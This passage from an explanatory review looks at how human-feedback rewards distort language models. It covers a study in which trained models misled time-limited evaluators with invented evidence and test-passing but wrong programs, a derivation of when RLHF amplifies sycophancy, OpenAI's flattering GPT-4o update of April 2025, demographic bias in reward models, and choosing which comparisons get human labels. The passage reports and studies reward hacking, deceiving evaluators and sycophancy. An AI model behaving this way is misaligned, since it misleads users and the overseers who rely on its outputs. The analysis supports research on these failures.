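| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators also became less accurate, and with the first reward they did worse than guessing. They spent slightly longer on each program after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

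The trained model's false arguments were more consistent and cited invented evidence that sounded more plausible. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed all the tests the evaluators wrote while failing most of the benchmark's own. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the model's answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

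The conditions exaggerate how bad people are at checking. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read, so nobody could read one properly in three minutes. The models were also small by current standards. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but those might be more convincing. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that explanations written by GPT-4o can change how plausible people find an answer, so the problem is not limited to models trained for approval.

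### When preference data rewards agreement

Annotators may also prefer a response because it agrees with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a trained policy more sycophantic, by which they mean more likely to endorse a false belief that the user has expressed. Let A(x, y) be 1 if response y endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. For the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the change in the probability of agreement is

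P(agree after training) − P(agree before) = Cov[A(x, y), exp(r(x, y)/β)] / Z(x)

The covariance is over responses sampled from the reference policy, and Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the same responses. (The paper defines β as the inverse of the KL weight used here.) Agreement increases exactly when agreeing responses tend to have above-average values of exp(r/β), meaning they are over-represented among high-reward responses.

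Because A is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side equals

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where p is the reference policy's probability of agreeing, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses and m₀ is the average over correcting ones. With a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference, the condition becomes simpler: agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher mean reward than correcting ones.

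A mild preference among annotators can have a large effect. Suppose 60% of them prefer the response that agrees with a false belief. A reward model that fits their choices scores that response log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher. If the reference policy agrees with the belief 20% of the time, the trained policy agrees 27% of the time with β = 1 and 94% with β = 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues add that a policy confident in its own knowledge is barely affected, because p(1 − p) is close to zero, but this holds only under weak optimisation. With β = 0.1 and the same reward gap, a policy that initially agrees 0.1% of the time ends up agreeing 5.5% of the time.

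Stronger optimisation can also turn an increase in agreement into a decrease. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually good, scores 3. Agreement has the higher mean reward, and training with β = 2 makes it more frequent. With stronger optimisation, at β = 1, the rare excellent corrections gain enough weight to make agreement less frequent.

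The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' preferences exactly, the gap in mean reward equals the average log-odds with which they prefer agreement in such pairs. Correction can therefore have the higher mean reward even when most annotators prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if 60% of annotators prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten but only 2% do in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

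Annotators might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as on Chatbot Arena.

One study tested how often three open reward models, trained on human comparisons, score agreement with the user above correction. The prompts were factual questions with either a user's suggestion added, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

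A reward model then chose the best of several responses from another policy. As the number of candidates grew, agreement increased on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and decreased on the others. The policy was also more sycophantic after PPO training.

These tests support the paper's account of optimisation better than its account of where the bias originates. None of them measured annotators' preferences, although the paper cites an earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people more often prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, other qualities being equal. The two sets of responses came from different instructions and may also differ in confidence or length, which affect reward models too. The reward models also favoured the correction on most prompts.

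Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level. It subtracts β · log(m₁/m₀) from every agreeing response when that quantity is positive. In the example with 60% of annotators, the penalty is 0.41 and agreement stays at 20%. The penalty applies only to prompts with a false belief, so developers must know which beliefs are false. They also need a detector of agreement that the policy cannot evade. The paper does not test this correction experimentally.

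### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure occurred in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the product's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update that made the model sycophantic added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither explanation rests on a published experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's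 memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial measured approval, as the new reward did, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased people too much. No evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the metrics are good.

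### Whose preferences the reward reflects

A reward model trained on one group's choices may represent another group badly. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score each possible answer to survey questions from the United States. Elle converted the scores into percentages with a softmax and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well, but matched some religious groups and people with more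 extreme political views relatively badly. Prompting a reward model to adopt a group's perspective did not remove these differences.

One weakness of the measure is that it depends on the size of the scores. If three answers score 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%. Dividing the scores by ten gives 37%, 33% and 30%, although the reward model's ranking is the same. A reward model with small score differences will therefore resemble any group whose members are evenly divided. The result also doesn't show that the annotators came from the groups that the models matched best, because each reward model was built on a language model whose training text also contained opinions.

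Training can amplify an imbalance in the labels. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. Every combination of fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO amplified the imbalance on the questions that training covered. For example, a group with 70% of the examples would get more than 70% of the model's agreement. Sequences that ended with GRPO amplified the imbalance least. Having the models reason before answering also reduced the amplification.

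Collecting balanced labels afterwards may not correct a model's bias. When Liu and colleagues ran DPO on an even mixture, starting from a model that already favoured one party, the model kept most of its preference. In the extreme cases, restoring balance required a clear majority of examples from the other party. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning restored balance with a roughly even mixture.

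### Choosing what people should label

Because human labels are expensive, some developers send only part of the data to people and let a model label the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study which comparisons to send when users have different tastes. A small Qwen model first estimates the probability p that a given person prefers the first response. Three larger models make their own estimates, with average μ. The expected squared error of the small model's label is then

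s = μ · (1 − p)² + (1 − μ) · p²

If the small model assigns a probability of 90% and the larger ones assign 30%, s is 0.57. If all of them assign 90%, s is 0.09. If the small model assigns 50%, s is 0.25 regardless of the larger models' probabilities. The method therefore prioritises labels that the small model is confident about but the larger models assign a low probability to, over labels that the small model is unsure about.

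Ding and colleagues then multiply this score by two weights, one that is higher for any group the developers consider especially important and one that is higher for people whose preferences the labels currently represent badly. In their main setting, members of the chosen group count double, and a comparison from someone with a label quality of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as one from someone at 0.9.

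With true labels on 20% of comparisons and model labels on the rest, DPO recovered 75% to 86% of the gap between training on model labels alone and training on true labels alone. The gap is in how well the policy predicts people's preferences, including those of people outside the training data. The method for choosing which comparisons get true labels also beat choosing them at random or by the small model's uncertainty. But the "people" were synthetic profiles whose true labels came from an existing dataset. Real annotators tire and contradict themselves, so the method may reduce labelling by less in practice.

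The benefit of sending disputed pairs to people depends on how independent the models' errors are. In the earlier example, the policy and scorer are each right on 70 of 100 pairs. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 42 pairs. When a person who is right 82% of the time labels those 42 and the other 58 keep the models' shared label, about 83 labels are correct, which is as good as having the person label all 100. Discarding the disputed pairs would lose all of the person's corrections. If the scorer shares most of the policy's errors, however, they disagree on only 12 pairs, and the same procedure gives about 74 correct labels.

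Slower, more careful labels are worth paying for when judging correctness. In Wen and colleagues' study, the reference answers to questions about passages came from three to five people working without a time limit. Paid evaluators given three minutes were wrong about 40% of the time, even before the model had learned to persuade them. Many of those evaluators were teachers, writers or editors, so skill alone did not make up for the lack of time. Expert labels are harder to justify on matters of taste, because they may only replace the users' preferences with the experts'.

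Models can also make human effort go further by suggesting labels or pointing out mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that when annotators had to supply a correction for every suggested label they rejected, they rejected fewer and let more errors through. Annotators with a less favourable attitude to AI were more accurate, though over half of the participants did not answer the questions about attitudes. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. If people had to give their own verdict before seeing the suggestion, accepting it would no longer save them effort. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested assistance, such as written critiques or debates between models, on subtle, misleading errors.

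Auditing only the disagreements misses pairs that the policy and scorer both label incorrectly. In the example with independent errors, they agree on the wrong label for 9 of the 58 undisputed pairs, and their outputs don't distinguish those 9 from the rest. If a person also labelled a random sample of 20 undisputed pairs, the sample would include about three of the 9 on average, enough to suggest that the models make some of the same mistakes.
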